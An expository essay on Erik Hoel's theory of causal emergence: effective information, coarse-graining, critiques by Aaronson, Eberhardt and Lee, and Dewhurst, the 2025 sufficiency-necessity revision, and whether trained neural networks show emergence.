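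Besides coarse-graining, a modeller can change the distribution by leaving states out. In another of Hoel's eight-state systems, six states lead anywhere at random and two always stay where they are. The full system has an EI of 0.63 bits, and a model containing only the two stable states has 1 bit. Another option is black-boxing, which hides a component's inner workings and keeps only its inputs and outputs, much as neuroscientists often treat a neuron as something that either fires or doesn't. In a simulated system of eight units, Hoel combined several of these choices and brought EI close to the channel capacity estimated by a numerical search over input distributions.

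The analogy also shows that a system can't gain from a macro level if the rows of its transition matrix are rearrangements of one another and the columns all have the same total, because the uniform distribution then already reaches the capacity. This wider class includes the two noisy pairs of states and any system in which every state has its own successor.

Grouping states is only partly comparable to Shannon's error-correcting codes, which reach capacity by spreading a message over many uses of a channel so that the receiver can repair mistakes. Grouping instead merges inputs that the channel can't distinguish and changes how often the experimenter uses the rest. A macro level comes closer to the micro system's capacity but never increases it.

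### What proponents conclude about higher-level causes

The theory responds to an argument associated with the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. If the micro level determines everything that happens, micro causes already account for every effect, and adding macro causes would count the same causation twice. On this view, a desire or a market crash is only a convenient summary of what the particles do.

Hoel and colleagues accept that the micro level determines the macro level and that causation happens at only one level at a time, but they reject the assumption that this must be the lowest level. They argue that if EI peaks at a macro level, causation happens there instead of at the micro level. They also suggest that fields such as economics exist separately from physics because causation is stronger at those levels, not just because the descriptions are convenient.

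In Quanta Magazine, Hoel applies the idea to people. Someone's atomic state is almost useless for predicting where their atoms will be in 12 hours, but at midday it is easy to predict that they'll be asleep by then. Hoel suggests that the scales with the highest EI may also explain why we notice objects such as rocks and planets. These examples are only illustrations, since nobody has computed the EI of a person at either level. Critics also dispute whether a higher EI means a stronger cause.

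The theory also allows for systems where the micro level carries more causal information. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* reports that this is true of many systems, specifically those without uncertainty at the micro level. Hoel acknowledges that no macro level could carry more causal information than the lowest level of physics if every state there had exactly one cause and one effect, but regards it as an open question whether physics is like that. Hoel has since called the original theory incomplete because it picks out a single best scale, whereas brains and computers seem to work at several. The revised theory tries to address this.

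### The suggested link to consciousness

Neuroscientists can describe a brain in terms of ion channels, neurons, columns of neurons or whole regions, over milliseconds or seconds. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the set of elements with the highest Φ, so it must also specify the scale at which those elements exist.

In *Can the macro beat the micro?* (2016), Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues repeated the comparison of scales with Φ in place of EI. In small simulated systems with noise or degeneracy, Φ could peak at a macro level. They propose that the scale at which Φ peaks in the brain is the scale of consciousness, which would explain why experience seems to unfold over tens to hundreds of milliseconds rather than the much shorter times of molecular events. Albantakis has guessed that the peak lies at microcolumns, groups of around 100 neurons.

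The 2013 result supports this proposal about consciousness only indirectly. It shows that a measure of causation can peak at a macro level, but the proposal depends on integrated information theory being right. Testing the proposal would also require measuring Φ in a brain at several scales.

### A different meaning of "emergent"

The "emergent abilities" of large language models are different from causal emergence. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues used the term for abilities that small models lack and large ones have, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small models. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 1% of the problems, one with 13 billion solved 8%, and one with 175 billion solved 80%. They note that some of these jumps become gradual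 improvements with a more continuous measure of success.

That kind of emergence compares the behaviour of different networks on a task, whereas causal emergence compares two descriptions of the same system and involves no task. The two threshold units show causal emergence without any training, and a language model could abruptly acquire an ability even if no macro level had a higher EI than the model's weights and activations.

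Krakauer and colleagues think most uses of the word "emergence" for language models are too loose. They would reserve it for networks that form coarse-grained internal variables that explain and predict their behaviour without reference to individual weights and activations. This is closer to Hoel's idea because it concerns levels of description, but their test is whether the coarse variables predict the network's behaviour, not whether they raise EI.

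## Does a macro-level gain show stronger causes?

A higher EI at the macro level does not by itself show that macro causes are stronger. The macro experiment sets the micro states with different probabilities than the micro experiment does, and describing the macro experiment at the micro level always gives at least as much information as describing it at the macro level. Hoel replies that each level should get its own randomised trial. Some other critics point out that the grouping with the highest EI can merge states with quite different effects, and others argue that a better description is not a new cause.

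### The macro experiment in micro terms

Grouping the states of the two threshold units into "on" (both units on) and "off" (the other three states) raised their EI from 0.81 bits to 1 bit. It also changed the probabilities of the micro states to 1/6 each for 00, 01 and 10, and 1/2 for 11. With these probabilities, the next micro state is 11 half the time and 00 the other half, and the present micro state always determines which, so the micro description also carries 1 bit.

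The same reasoning holds for any system and any grouping. Let S be the micro state that the experimenter sets and S′ the micro state that follows, and let M and M′ be the groups they belong to. The macro experimenter picks M uniformly and then picks S at random from its members. Because S determines M, and S′ determines M′, the information between S and S′ splits into three parts:

I(S;S′) = I(M;M′) + I(S;M′|M) + I(S;S′|M′)

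Here I(M;M′) is the macro EI. I(S;M′|M) is what the choice of a particular member reveals about the next group once we know the present group. I(S;S′|M′) is what the present micro state reveals about which member of the next group will follow. Mutual information is never negative, so

macro EI ≤ I(S;S′)

as long as both sides use the macro experimenter's probabilities. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a theorem that no processing of a signal can add information about its source. Grouping is a form of processing.

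Each way of grouping the threshold units gives the four micro states different probabilities:

| Description | Probabilities of 00, 01, 10, 11 | Micro information | Macro EI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether both are on | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| How many units are on | 1/3, 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 | 0.92 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Whether any is on | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.65 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Whether the two agree | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0 bits |

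The macro level scores the same as the micro level in the top two rows and lower in the others. In the third row, the missing 0.46 bits are information about which "on" state the experimenter chose, which matters because 11 stays on while 01 and 10 switch off. In the last row, the two units always agree in the next state, so the macro description can't distinguish 00 from 11.

Keeping the next state in full detail can recover some of this loss. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) lets an investigator group only the present states while still making the macro states equally likely. For the "agree" grouping, this raises the macro figure from 0 to 0.31 bits, still well below 0.81.

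The 0.19-bit gain for the "both on" grouping appears only when we compare the macro level in one experiment with the micro level in another. Both levels have 0.81 bits if the four micro states are equally likely, and 1 bit if the two macro states are equally likely.

### Aaronson's criticism and Hoel's reply

Aaronson's June 2017 blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, makes this objection using a version of Hoel's eight-state system in which the first seven states all lead to state 1. Grouping those seven raises EI from 0.54 bits to 1 bit, and Aaronson calls the whole gain "a normalization issue". Giving the eight states equal probabilities makes the group seven times as likely as the remaining state, but the macro calculation treats the two as equally likely. If the macro probabilities had to follow from the micro ones, the gain would vanish, because the micro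 state determines the macro state.

Aaronson accepts that higher-level causes exist. People scratch their noses because they itch, and a useful explanation of why air travel has got worse would mention economics, not quarks. He rejects the idea that such causes are a problem for reductionism, the view that the laws governing a system's smallest parts determine all its behaviour. The post's title, which seems to announce a change of mind, introduces a satire on the politics of 2017.

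Hoel (2016) had anticipated part of the criticism, that the experimenter imposes causal emergence by choosing the interventions. Hoel answered that the interventions reveal an existing causal structure, and that natural inputs might drive some systems with the same probabilities as an experimenter intervening at the macro level. Aaronson responds that unknown influences could produce many other distributions.

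Hoel gives a fuller reply in *A primer on causal emergence* (2021), arguing that using one distribution at both levels has absurd results. Suppose a light switch has far more atomic arrangements in the "up" position than in the "down" position. If every arrangement is equally likely, the switch is almost always up, and the information between switch and bulb is close to zero. Measuring how strongly the switch controls the light would then require us to count its atomic arrangements.

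This is a good reason not to impose the uniform micro distribution on the macro level. But we can instead apply the macro experimenter's probabilities to the micro states, so that scoring the macro level doesn't require counting atoms. The switch then still has 1 bit, and the micro description has at least 1 bit too.

Hoel's complaint also applies to the micro EI in the original comparison. In a system with 1,023 equivalent states and one stable state, the micro EI is about 0.01 bits only because so many states are equivalent. If counting arrangements is a bad way to measure the strength of a cause, then the micro EI is also a poor baseline for measuring a gain.

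Hoel also objects to this reversed comparison, because it intervenes on the micro level as if it were a macro level. In one example, a system has elements A, B, C and D, and the macro model leaves out D. Using the same interventions at both levels would mean leaving D out of the micro level, which would then no longer be the micro level. But an experimenter who holds D fixed can still record its state, so holding it fixed changes the experiment without making the description coarser.

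Hoel also correctly points out that with any other distribution the measure is no longer EI and doesn't split neatly into determinism, degeneracy and size. But this doesn't establish that EI is the right measure for comparing levels. Hoel admits that nobody has proved EI to be the uniquely correct measure of causation, and considers this a better criticism than Aaronson's. The 2025 revision of the theory addresses this criticism by building on sufficiency and necessity.

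Mutual information under observed frequencies showed no overall gain, but Comolatti and Hoel add in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* that it is not traditionally a causal measure. They consider EI conservative compared with the other measures they tested. However, the data-processing argument doesn't depend on observed frequencies, because its probabilities come from the macro experimenter's interventions.

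Hoel and Aaronson disagree about what to hold fixed when comparing the two levels. Hoel treats the states at each level as equally likely, which makes sense if the strength of a cause is whatever a balanced trial of that cause would show. Aaronson uses the same experiment at both levels, which makes sense if we want to know whether the macro level does anything that the micro level does not. Aaronson is right on the second question. Comparing channel capacities avoids choosing a distribution, and the macro level's capacity can't be higher than the micro level's because grouping states never increases capacity.

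### States with different effects can share a group

Even if we accept the comparison, the grouping with the highest EI might not be a good causal description. Eberhardt and Lee (2022) show in *Causal Emergence* that maximising EI can merge states with quite different effects. One of Hoel's own examples merges seven states, even though one of them never leads to two particular members of the group and another leads to those two with probabilities of 1/7 and 2/7.

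Eberhardt and Lee then searched numerically for more extreme cases among systems with three states. In one system, one state leads to a particular next state with probability 0.7 and to the other two with about equal probability. Another state has roughly even chances of two outcomes and a small chance of the third. The absolute differences between the two states' transition probabilities add up to 0.8, where identical distributions give 0 and distributions with no outcome in common give 2. Merging the two states still raises EI slightly.

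A simpler matrix has the same distance of 0.8 between its first two rows:

| Present state | Next A | Next B | Next C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The micro EI is 0.997 bits, and grouping A with B raises EI to 1 bit. If we change the first row to 0.71 and 0.29, the micro EI rises to 1.002 bits, and grouping lowers EI instead. Eberhardt and Lee found similar fragility in their system. A small shift of probability in one row was enough to keep two states from being grouped, even though their rows were still more similar to each other than to the third.

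They object because such groups make interventions ambiguous. The standard example is total cholesterol, the sum of low-density (LDL) and high-density (HDL) cholesterol. Suppose that LDL promotes heart disease and HDL prevents it. Raising total cholesterol by ten units then has no definite effect, because it could mean adding ten units of LDL, ten of HDL or any mixture of the two. The remedy in medicine was to stop treating total cholesterol as one cause.

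Hoel's method avoids the ambiguity by giving the members of a group equal probability, as though every change in total cholesterol were half LDL and half HDL. Eberhardt and Lee call this rule ad hoc. When someone sets a thermostat, the air ends up in one arrangement of molecules, not in an average over every arrangement with that temperature, some of which are very uneven. They suggest it would be more realistic to choose the arrangement closest to the present one.

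In the paper's published reviews, the reviewers disagreed about how serious this is. One was not convinced by the cholesterol example because merging HDL and LDL should lower EI if their effects cancel out, so the method would tend to reject the group. This reviewer also saw nothing wrong in principle with judging a group only by its total causal power. Another found the criticism compelling. Causal models can average over patients who respond differently to the same treatment, but they assume that a cause has the same effect however it is set, and an ambiguous variable breaks that assumption.

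Merging A and B in the matrix above is partly defensible. A and B differ only in how they divide their outcomes between A and B, and neither ever leads to C, so the macro state is not ambiguous if the only question is whether the next state will be C. Eberhardt and Lee similarly suggest grouping causes and effects separately. A goalkeeper who only needs to know whether a penalty kick will go left or right can describe the kick coarsely, but predicting exactly where the ball will land may require every detail.

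Ambiguity can also survive in the coarse effect. Suppose that C is a breakdown that nobody can repair:

| Present state | Next A | Next B | Next C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The micro EI is 0.709 bits. Grouping A and B into a macro state called "working" gives 0.717 bits, the highest of any grouping. A system in state A never breaks down at the next step, and one in state B does so one time in four. The macro matrix averages these into a one in eight chance for any working system. An engineer choosing between A and B would want to know the difference, but choosing the grouping with the highest EI removes it.

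Other approaches forbid grouping states that have different downstream effects. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* describes this condition as common to existing definitions of causal abstraction, and treats it as a limitation because it rules out many useful summaries. Eberhardt and Lee also consider a complete ban too strict, and would allow groups of states with very similar effects. That requires a measure of similarity and a threshold, and EI provides neither.

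### The result can depend on the time step

Eberhardt and Lee's second result is that two operations on a transition matrix generally give different results depending on which is done first, though they argue that the order should not matter. One operation, which they call abstraction, replaces the matrix with its highest-EI grouping. The other, a form of marginalisation, skips the intermediate step and describes how the system changes over two steps at once. In their three-state example, one order merges the first two states and the other keeps all three separate.

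Changing 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.2 in the simpler matrix produces the same problem. Over one step, the micro EI is 1.10 bits, which exceeds the 1-bit maximum for two states, so the investigator keeps all three states and then works out their two-step matrix. An investigator who starts with the two-step matrix finds that A leads to A with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and to B with probability 0.32. The micro EI over two steps is only 0.98 bits, so this investigator merges A with B, leaving two states. The number of causal states found therefore depends on whether the system is recorded at every step or every other step.

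A defender of EI could answer that different time scales deserve different descriptions, since small differences fade with time. Neither description makes a false prediction here, because grouping A with B correctly predicts whether the system will be in C over any number of steps. EI can therefore still be useful for choosing a description at a given time scale. But the result weakens the claim that EI finds the level at which causation really happens, because the level it picks changes with how often someone measures the system.

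Eberhardt and Lee trace the problem to the uniform distribution, which the experimenter imposes on the system. After one step, the system's dynamics usually leave some states more likely than others, but the method makes them equally likely again for the next step.

The claim that causation happens at the level with the highest EI also requires that there be only one such level. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* notes that maximising EI gives an objective standard for choosing a grouping only if the solution is unique. Eberhardt and Lee suspect, but have not proved, that two groupings can tie for the highest EI even when neither is a coarser version of the other. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, argue from a general theory of levels that emergence is always relative to a chosen grouping and property, and that picking the best grouping guarantees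 neither a unique answer nor emergence.

### What consistency between levels adds

Hoel now requires a macro level to be dynamically consistent with the micro level, and tests this by comparing random walkers moving through the two levels' matrices. The test rules out the "whether any is on" grouping, which mispredicted the future of the threshold units. By adding this test, Hoel concedes that a high EI alone does not make a macro level legitimate.

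But the test does not answer the other objections. The "both on" grouping is perfectly consistent, but all of its gain comes from changing the probabilities. Merging A with B in the matrix with 0.8 and 0.2 is consistent over any number of steps, but whether this grouping has the highest EI still depends on the time step.

The breakdown example can also pass. If walkers start evenly spread between A and B, the ones still working stay evenly spread, since each row gives A and B equal probabilities. The fraction still working after k steps is (7/8)^k at both levels. The macro matrix correctly predicts the behavior of this population but still mispredicts what happens to a system that someone sets to A.

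### A better description or a new cause?

Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, accepts that EI can be higher at a macro level but argues that the gain is epistemic, meaning that it improves what an investigator can predict and explain without adding new causal power.

One of Dewhurst's reasons concerns the interventionist account of causation behind EI, which says that X causes Y if intervening on X would change Y. The philosopher James Woodward developed this account mainly to explain how scientists use causal claims, without settling what causation ultimately is. Dewhurst concludes that a measure based on it can support new causal explanations but isn't well suited to showing that new causal powers exist.

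The other reason is supervenience. Every macro state is also some micro state, so any intervention on the macro level is also an intervention on the micro level. Philosophers call such an intervention "fat-handed" because it changes more than its target. Extra causal power in the macro intervention would require a matching change at the micro level, but the micro level has undergone the same intervention. As Dewhurst puts it, "nothing has changed other than our way of describing the system". The data-processing argument makes this quantitative, since the micro description of the macro experiment always carries at least as much information as the macro description.

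Dewhurst grants Hoel that EI gives a formal method for working out when a coarse description is more useful than a detailed one, and so when a science such as biology or economics is the right tool. Dewhurst also accepts that the regularities EI finds can be real in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's sense, where a pattern is real if it allows a more efficient description than a list of every detail. If causation is nothing more than informational relations of this kind, Dewhurst adds, the macro level might even count as emergent in a modest sense. But emergence in that sense would not show that minds have powers beyond those of neurons.

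Hoel accepts supervenience but claims more than Dewhurst's reading allows. According to the 2021 reply, causal interpretations are neither relative nor arbitrary, and one of them is best. Dewhurst's criticism of this claim depends on a view of causation that an interventionist could reject. Aaronson's criticism does not depend on such a view, because an interventionist can also ask what the micro level shows in the same experiment.

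*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* reports an intermediate position from a recent article by Yurchenko, who accepts that causes between macro variables, such as an oil shortage raising the price of rice, are no less real than micro ones. Yurchenko treats relations that cross levels, such as the effect of a whole market on one trader, as reasons or explanations instead of causes. On this view, macro causes don't have to be stronger than micro causes to be genuine, so a defence of economics or psychology doesn't need a gain in EI.

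### Which objections affect the EI of a single layer?

All these objections apply to anyone who groups the units of a trained network and reports a higher EI for the groups. Testing the first takes little computation once a transition matrix exists. The test is to recalculate the micro information using the probabilities that the macro experiment implies for the micro states. No macro-level gain will remain, because of the data-processing inequality.

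Few of these criticisms affect the EI that Marrow and colleagues measured, because the study never compared levels. It used the same uniform noise for a layer throughout training, so a change in the layer's EI can't come from a change in the input probabilities. Sorting activations into bins is a kind of grouping, but the bins have equal widths, so choosing a bin uniformly and then a value uniformly within it gives the same distribution as choosing a value uniformly. Dewhurst's criticism doesn't apply either, because measuring how a layer responds to interventions doesn't require any claim about new causal powers.

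The capped connection with a weight of 2 is mildly ambiguous. Input values in the same low bin can lead to two different output bins, so setting the input to that bin has no single effect. Finer bins don't remove this uncertainty, but they bring the two possible outputs closer together.

The dependence on intermediate steps also appears in networks, with layers in place of time steps. In the chain with weights of 0.5 and 2, which returns its input unchanged, the two connections have EI values of 2 and 1.72 bits with 8 bins, but the EI from the chain's input to its output is 3 bits. The chain seems to transmit more than either connection because the middle unit passes on its exact activation, while the separate measurements sort that activation into bins. The second measurement also sets the middle unit to uniform noise across its whole range, although its activation never exceeds 0.5 when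 the connections work together. We therefore can't infer the EI of a stack of layers from the EI of each layer and have to measure it directly.

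## Does the 2025 revision of the theory meet the objections?

The revision answers some of the objections but not the main one. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel no longer ranks levels by EI. He scores each level by how predictable and how distinct its transitions are, regardless of how many states it has. A macro level can now score higher without any change to the probabilities of the micro states, which was the step Aaronson objected to. But the micro description still carries at least as much information as the macro one, and a very small description can score higher than a far more informative one.

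### Sufficiency and necessity

Hoel wanted a theory that didn't depend on the uniform distribution or pick out a single best level. The Intrinsic Perspective's *I figured out how to engineer emergence* says the focus on a single level came from habit, because the three people who wrote the 2013 paper also worked on integrated information theory, where the aim is always to find one dominant scale.

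The replacement rests on the study by Comolatti and Hoel, who compared over a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. They found that nearly all of them combine two quantities, which they call causal primitives. Sufficiency is how surely the cause brings the effect, and necessity is how rarely the effect comes without it:

sufficiency = P(e | do(c))

necessity = 1 − P(e | do(some cause other than c))

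When its switch is up, the bulb is on 80% of the time, so putting the switch up has a sufficiency of 0.8 for the bulb being on. The necessity is 1, because the bulb is never on when the switch is down.

Many of the measures differ only in how they scale the same sum. The philosopher Ellery Eells's measure is sufficiency + necessity − 1, or 0.8 for the bulb. The psychologist Patricia Cheng's measure divides this sum by necessity, which also gives 0.8. A measure based on the philosopher David Lewis's work divides it by sufficiency, which gives 1. Judea Pearl derived all three formulas as special cases of a more general framework.

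Necessity depends on which alternatives count. Comolatti and Hoel use a standard example in which a friend forgets to water your plant and it dies. If every conceivable alternative counts equally, the Queen of England also caused its death, because she could have watered it. They therefore favour "local" interventions, which compare a state only with similar ones.

The main test system has 16 states in two groups of eight, and every state always jumps to the other group. The tests varied how randomly the states jump and how much their destinations overlap. All the measures showed macro-level gains in at least some settings, mostly where the micro level was noisy or its effects overlapped.

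This agreement is weaker evidence than a dozen separate confirmations, because measures built from the same two quantities should be expected to agree. The system's two-state macro level is also perfectly predictable by construction, which leaves plenty of room for gains whenever the micro level is noisy. A second system, made of noisy logic gates, lacks that guarantee, and most measures showed gains there too. Two measures gave odd results: one based on flipping single bits showed gains in every condition, and the Lewis measure averaged out to zero. Comolatti and Hoel suggest that both may be poor measures of causation, but discounting the measures that disagree makes the remaining agreement less impressive.

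### The new score

Hoel scores a level by adding its sufficiency and necessity, averaged over all transitions, and subtracting 1 so that the result lies between 0 and 1. The version used for most of the theory replaces them with their information-theoretic counterparts:

score = determinism + specificity − 1

where specificity is 1 − degeneracy. The score is therefore the old effectiveness, or EI without its factor for size.

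In the network of two threshold units, the score rises from 0.41 at the micro level to 1 for the grouping "both on" against "not both on". The theory then divides this gain among the groupings on the way up. A path starts at the micro level and merges states step by step:

| Step | Groups | Determinism | Specificity | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro level | 00 / 01 / 10 / 11 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 | – |
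| 1 | 00, 01 / 10 / 11 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 00, 01, 10 / 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |

The new measure of causal emergence is the total gain, which is 0.59 here. Step 1 accounts for 29% of it and step 2 for 71%. To choose a path, Hoel takes the highest-scoring grouping as the endpoint, breaks ties by choosing the one with the most states, and follows the longest route to it. If one uses sufficiency and necessity instead, the micro level scores 0.5 and the total gain is 0.5, so the amount of emergence depends on the version used.

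Under the old theory, the macro level replaced the micro level as the place where causation happens. In the revision both contribute, 0.41 from the micro level and 0.59 from the levels above. This removes the awkward claim that a system's smallest parts cause nothing because a coarser description has a slightly higher EI.

Hoel also measures how evenly a path spreads its gains. If p is each step's share of the total, emergent complexity is the entropy of the shares:

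emergent complexity = −Σ p log₂ p

The emergent complexity of the threshold units is 0.87 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit for two steps. Hoel compares two systems of eight states that both end in two groups of four. In the first, the members of each group behave identically, most of the gain comes at the last step, and the emergent complexity is 1.67 bits. In the second, one member of each group behaves differently from the others, which spreads the gain more evenly and gives an emergent complexity of 2.07 bits.

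This number measures how evenly the gains are spread across the steps, not how large they are. The first system gains about 0.27 in total and the second 0.13. Merging eight states into two, one pair at a time, takes six steps, so a system with six equal gains of 0.001 would have the maximum complexity of 2.58 bits. The formula also requires every step to raise the score, because a step that lowered it would have a negative share.

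### Gains that EI misses

Hoel offers a system of eight states as a case that EI gets wrong. The states form two groups of four, and each state moves at random to any member of its own group. Hoel then gradually raises the probability that a state stays where it is, until no state ever moves. The macro level, which records only the group, is the same throughout. The table gives the values at the start, the midpoint and the end, along with a point close to the end:

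| Probability of staying put | Micro EI | Macro EI | Micro score | Macro score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (start) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.625 (midpoint) | 1.45 bits | 1 bit | 0.48 | 1 |
| 0.97 | 2.76 bits | 1 bit | 0.92 | 1 |
| 1 (end) | 3 bits | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |

The new score shows a gain of 0.67 at the start, which shrinks to zero as the micro states become predictable, whereas EI never shows a gain. If causal emergence is supposed to be about noise that disappears at a coarser level, the new score is a real improvement.

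Hoel's other improvement is that gains persist when both levels use the observed distribution, which makes the macro probabilities follow directly from the micro ones. The system of eight states is an example. It never crosses between its two groups, so its long-run frequencies depend on where it starts. If it is equally likely to start in either group, each state occurs one time in eight and each group half the time. The experiment is then the same at both levels, and the score still rises from 0.33 at the micro level to 1 at the macro level.

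Aaronson's objection therefore no longer applies in its original form. But both levels carry 1 bit of information, and their scores differ only because that bit is divided by log₂ 8 = 3 at the micro level and by log₂ 2 = 1 at the macro level, which gives 1/3 and 1. At the midpoint, the macro level carries less information than the micro level and still has twice the score. In general, grouping can't add information when both levels share the same probabilities, so any rise in determinism plus specificity must come from dividing by a smaller logarithm. The versions based on sufficiency can rise for a related reason, since landing somewhere in a group is easier than landing on one particular member.

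Subtracting 1 does prevent the simplest form of this effect. If every state leads to every other at random, grouping raises sufficiency and lowers necessity by the same amount, so the score stays at zero.

The Intrinsic Perspective accurately describes the dispute over the uniform distribution as "side-stepped". The new score instead measures how much of a description's own capacity its transitions use. That is a sensible way to judge a description, but it doesn't show that the macro level adds anything to what the micro level does, so Dewhurst's objection stands.

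A reader of The Intrinsic Perspective asked whether a gain means more than a better description. The reply in the comments was that the macro level adds error correction, by analogy with an XOR gate, whose output nobody can predict from one input alone. The analogy is imperfect because a complete micro description corresponds to knowing both inputs.

### A small description can beat an informative one

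Without the size factor, a two-state description can score higher than a thousand-state description that transmits several times as much information. Suppose a system has 1,024 states divided into two equal groups. At each step, the system stays in its current state with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves to a random other state in the same group.

| Description | States | EI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
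| Micro level | 1,024 | 4.50 bits | 0.45 |
| Which half | 2 | 1 bit | 1 |

The path ends at the two halves, because no finer grouping is free of noise. The micro level gets 0.45 of the total score and the levels above it get 0.55, although the final description discards more than three quarters of the information. The old theory would have kept the micro level here, since its EI is higher.

A defender could say that the two-state description doesn't replace the micro level, and that the two-state description's share shrinks when the micro level is reliable. If each state stayed the same 99% of the time, the micro level's EI would be 9.83 bits and its score 0.98, leaving only 0.02 for grouping. This is a fair answer to the worry that large descriptions get no credit, but it doesn't help someone choose which level to work with. For that, Hoel suggests choosing the highest-scoring level with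 the most states, or putting the size factor back, which restores the old analysis.

As another safeguard, Liu and Zhang want a coarse-graining to predict its own future and each macro state to be a good stand-in for the micro states it summarises. The two halves would meet only the first condition, because knowing which half the system is in still leaves 9 bits of uncertainty about its micro state.

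### Which states can share a group?

Eberhardt and Lee objected that the method can merge states with different effects. Whether the 2025 revision meets this objection depends on the consistency check. Without that check, the score makes the problem worse. In the breakdown example, only one of the two working states can fail at the next step. Merging them barely raises EI, but it raises the score from 0.45 to 0.72.

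Earlier work by Klein and Hoel compared only the long-run behavior of the two levels. The breakdown example passes that test because the system eventually breaks at both levels. Hoel's 2025 test is stricter. It starts a random walker in every possible state, follows the walker for five time steps at both levels, and rejects the grouping if the predictions differ at all. If "every possible state" means every micro state, the grouping in the breakdown example fails, because the macro level mispredicts a system that starts in the first working state.

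Read this way, the check requires strong lumpability, which means that all members of a group must have the same total probability of moving to each group. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) gives Kemeny and Snell's theorem that a grouped system follows fixed transition probabilities of its own, whatever the starting distribution over micro states, if and only if the grouping has this property. The same requirement would rule out total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease.

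The check still allows merging states that lead to different members of the same group. Suppose that A and B each stay where they are 99% of the time and otherwise swap, while C never changes. Merging A with B passes the check and raises the score from 0.97 to 1, even though choosing between A and B almost completely determines the next state. EI is higher when they are kept separate, at 1.53 bits against 1 bit after merging. The merger is harmless if we care only about reaching C, but distinguishing A from B requires going back to the micro level.

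The revision reduces the dependence on the time step in at least one case. When A and B swap 20% of the time, the new score, unlike EI, favours merging them over one step as well as over two, although the gain is 0.30 over one step and 0.38 over two.

In practice the strict check may exclude too much. Probabilities estimated from data are almost never exactly equal, so a rule that discards groupings with any discrepancy would leave very few. Loosening the rule would again require a similarity threshold.

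### Many paths, and too many groupings

Hoel acknowledges that the theory follows one path, although most systems have many paths that don't form a single sequence. He also acknowledges that the number of possible groupings grows rapidly with the size of the system, from 4,140 for eight states to about 10³⁵ for 40.

Hoel adapts a shortcut that estimates the gain from the micro matrix alone, using its singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of several independent directions. The estimate is the second-largest singular value minus the average of all but the largest. For the eight-state system at its starting point, this gives 0.86, which exactly matches the gain in sufficiency plus necessity. For the two threshold units it gives 0.67, which overestimates the true gains of 0.50 or 0.59.

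Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, consider all paths instead of a single one. They compare each grouping's score with the best score among all the finer groupings that lead to it, and keep the grouping only if its score is higher. The groupings they keep form what they call the emergent hierarchy. In one system of five states, they keep only four of the 51 groupings above the micro level. The grouping with the largest gain separates the system into its starting state, a cycle and its end states.

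The gains no longer add up to a fixed total, as Jansma and Hoel acknowledge. For the two threshold units, each of three groupings into three states raises the score from 0.41 to 0.58 and is credited with the full gain of 0.17. Together with 0.41 for the micro level and 0.42 for the final grouping, the contributions add up to 1.35, although the highest possible score is 1. These numbers can rank groupings, but they are not shares of a fixed amount of causation.

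Jansma and Hoel use the full set of paths to measure complexity in two ways. Path entropy averages the old emergent complexity measure over the paths, and row negentropy measures how unequal the gains are among groupings with the same number of states. They applied both to networks of 40 nodes, treating each node as a state and each link as a possible transition. New nodes attached preferentially to well-connected ones, and the researchers varied the strength of this preference. The product of the two measures peaked near the strength that produces "scale-free" networks, in which a few nodes have very many links. They tested five networks at each strength and searched only some of the groupings, so the peak is suggestive but its exact position is uncertain.

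They also designed systems in which exactly one grouping contributes anything beyond the micro level (one of 877 in their seven-state examples). These systems use cycles, in which the system stays in its current state with probability 0.2 and otherwise moves to the next. Merging part of a cycle doesn't raise the score, but merging all of it produces a single state that never changes.

Unlike Hoel's earlier paper, Jansma and Hoel's doesn't apply the consistency check. They report that the check made no significant difference to their results, but they don't show the data. Without the check, the breakdown grouping is allowed again, so the answer to Eberhardt and Lee holds only for the version of the new theory that includes the check. All their calculations also start from a transition matrix that they know exactly, but an investigator studying a real system would first have to estimate it.

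## Has causal emergence been found in trained networks?

Nobody appears to have shown that a macro level of a trained network has a higher EI than the network's units. Marrow and colleagues measured the EI of single layers in 2020 but did not compare levels, so their results are not evidence for or against causal emergence in trained networks. Several groups have since reported emergence in trained networks and agents, but they used other measures and mostly computed them from recorded activity instead of interventions. These measures and EI can all give conflicting results, even for a system of two units.

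### Why a direct test is difficult

Hoel's theory describes how a system's state affects its own next state, so the same grouping of states has to apply to both causes and effects. Successive feedforward layers don't fit this scheme. They consist of different units, often in different numbers, so grouping the first layer's states doesn't determine how to group the second's.

Grouping the two layers separately would make gains in EI too easy to find. For example, grouping the three inputs that turn on an OR unit raises its EI from 0.81 bits to 1 bit. For any noiseless layer of binary units that can produce K different outputs, grouping the inputs by the output they lead to gives an EI of log₂ K. The micro EI is the entropy of the output, which is lower unless all K outputs are equally common. An untrained layer with random weights would therefore nearly always show causal emergence by this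 test.

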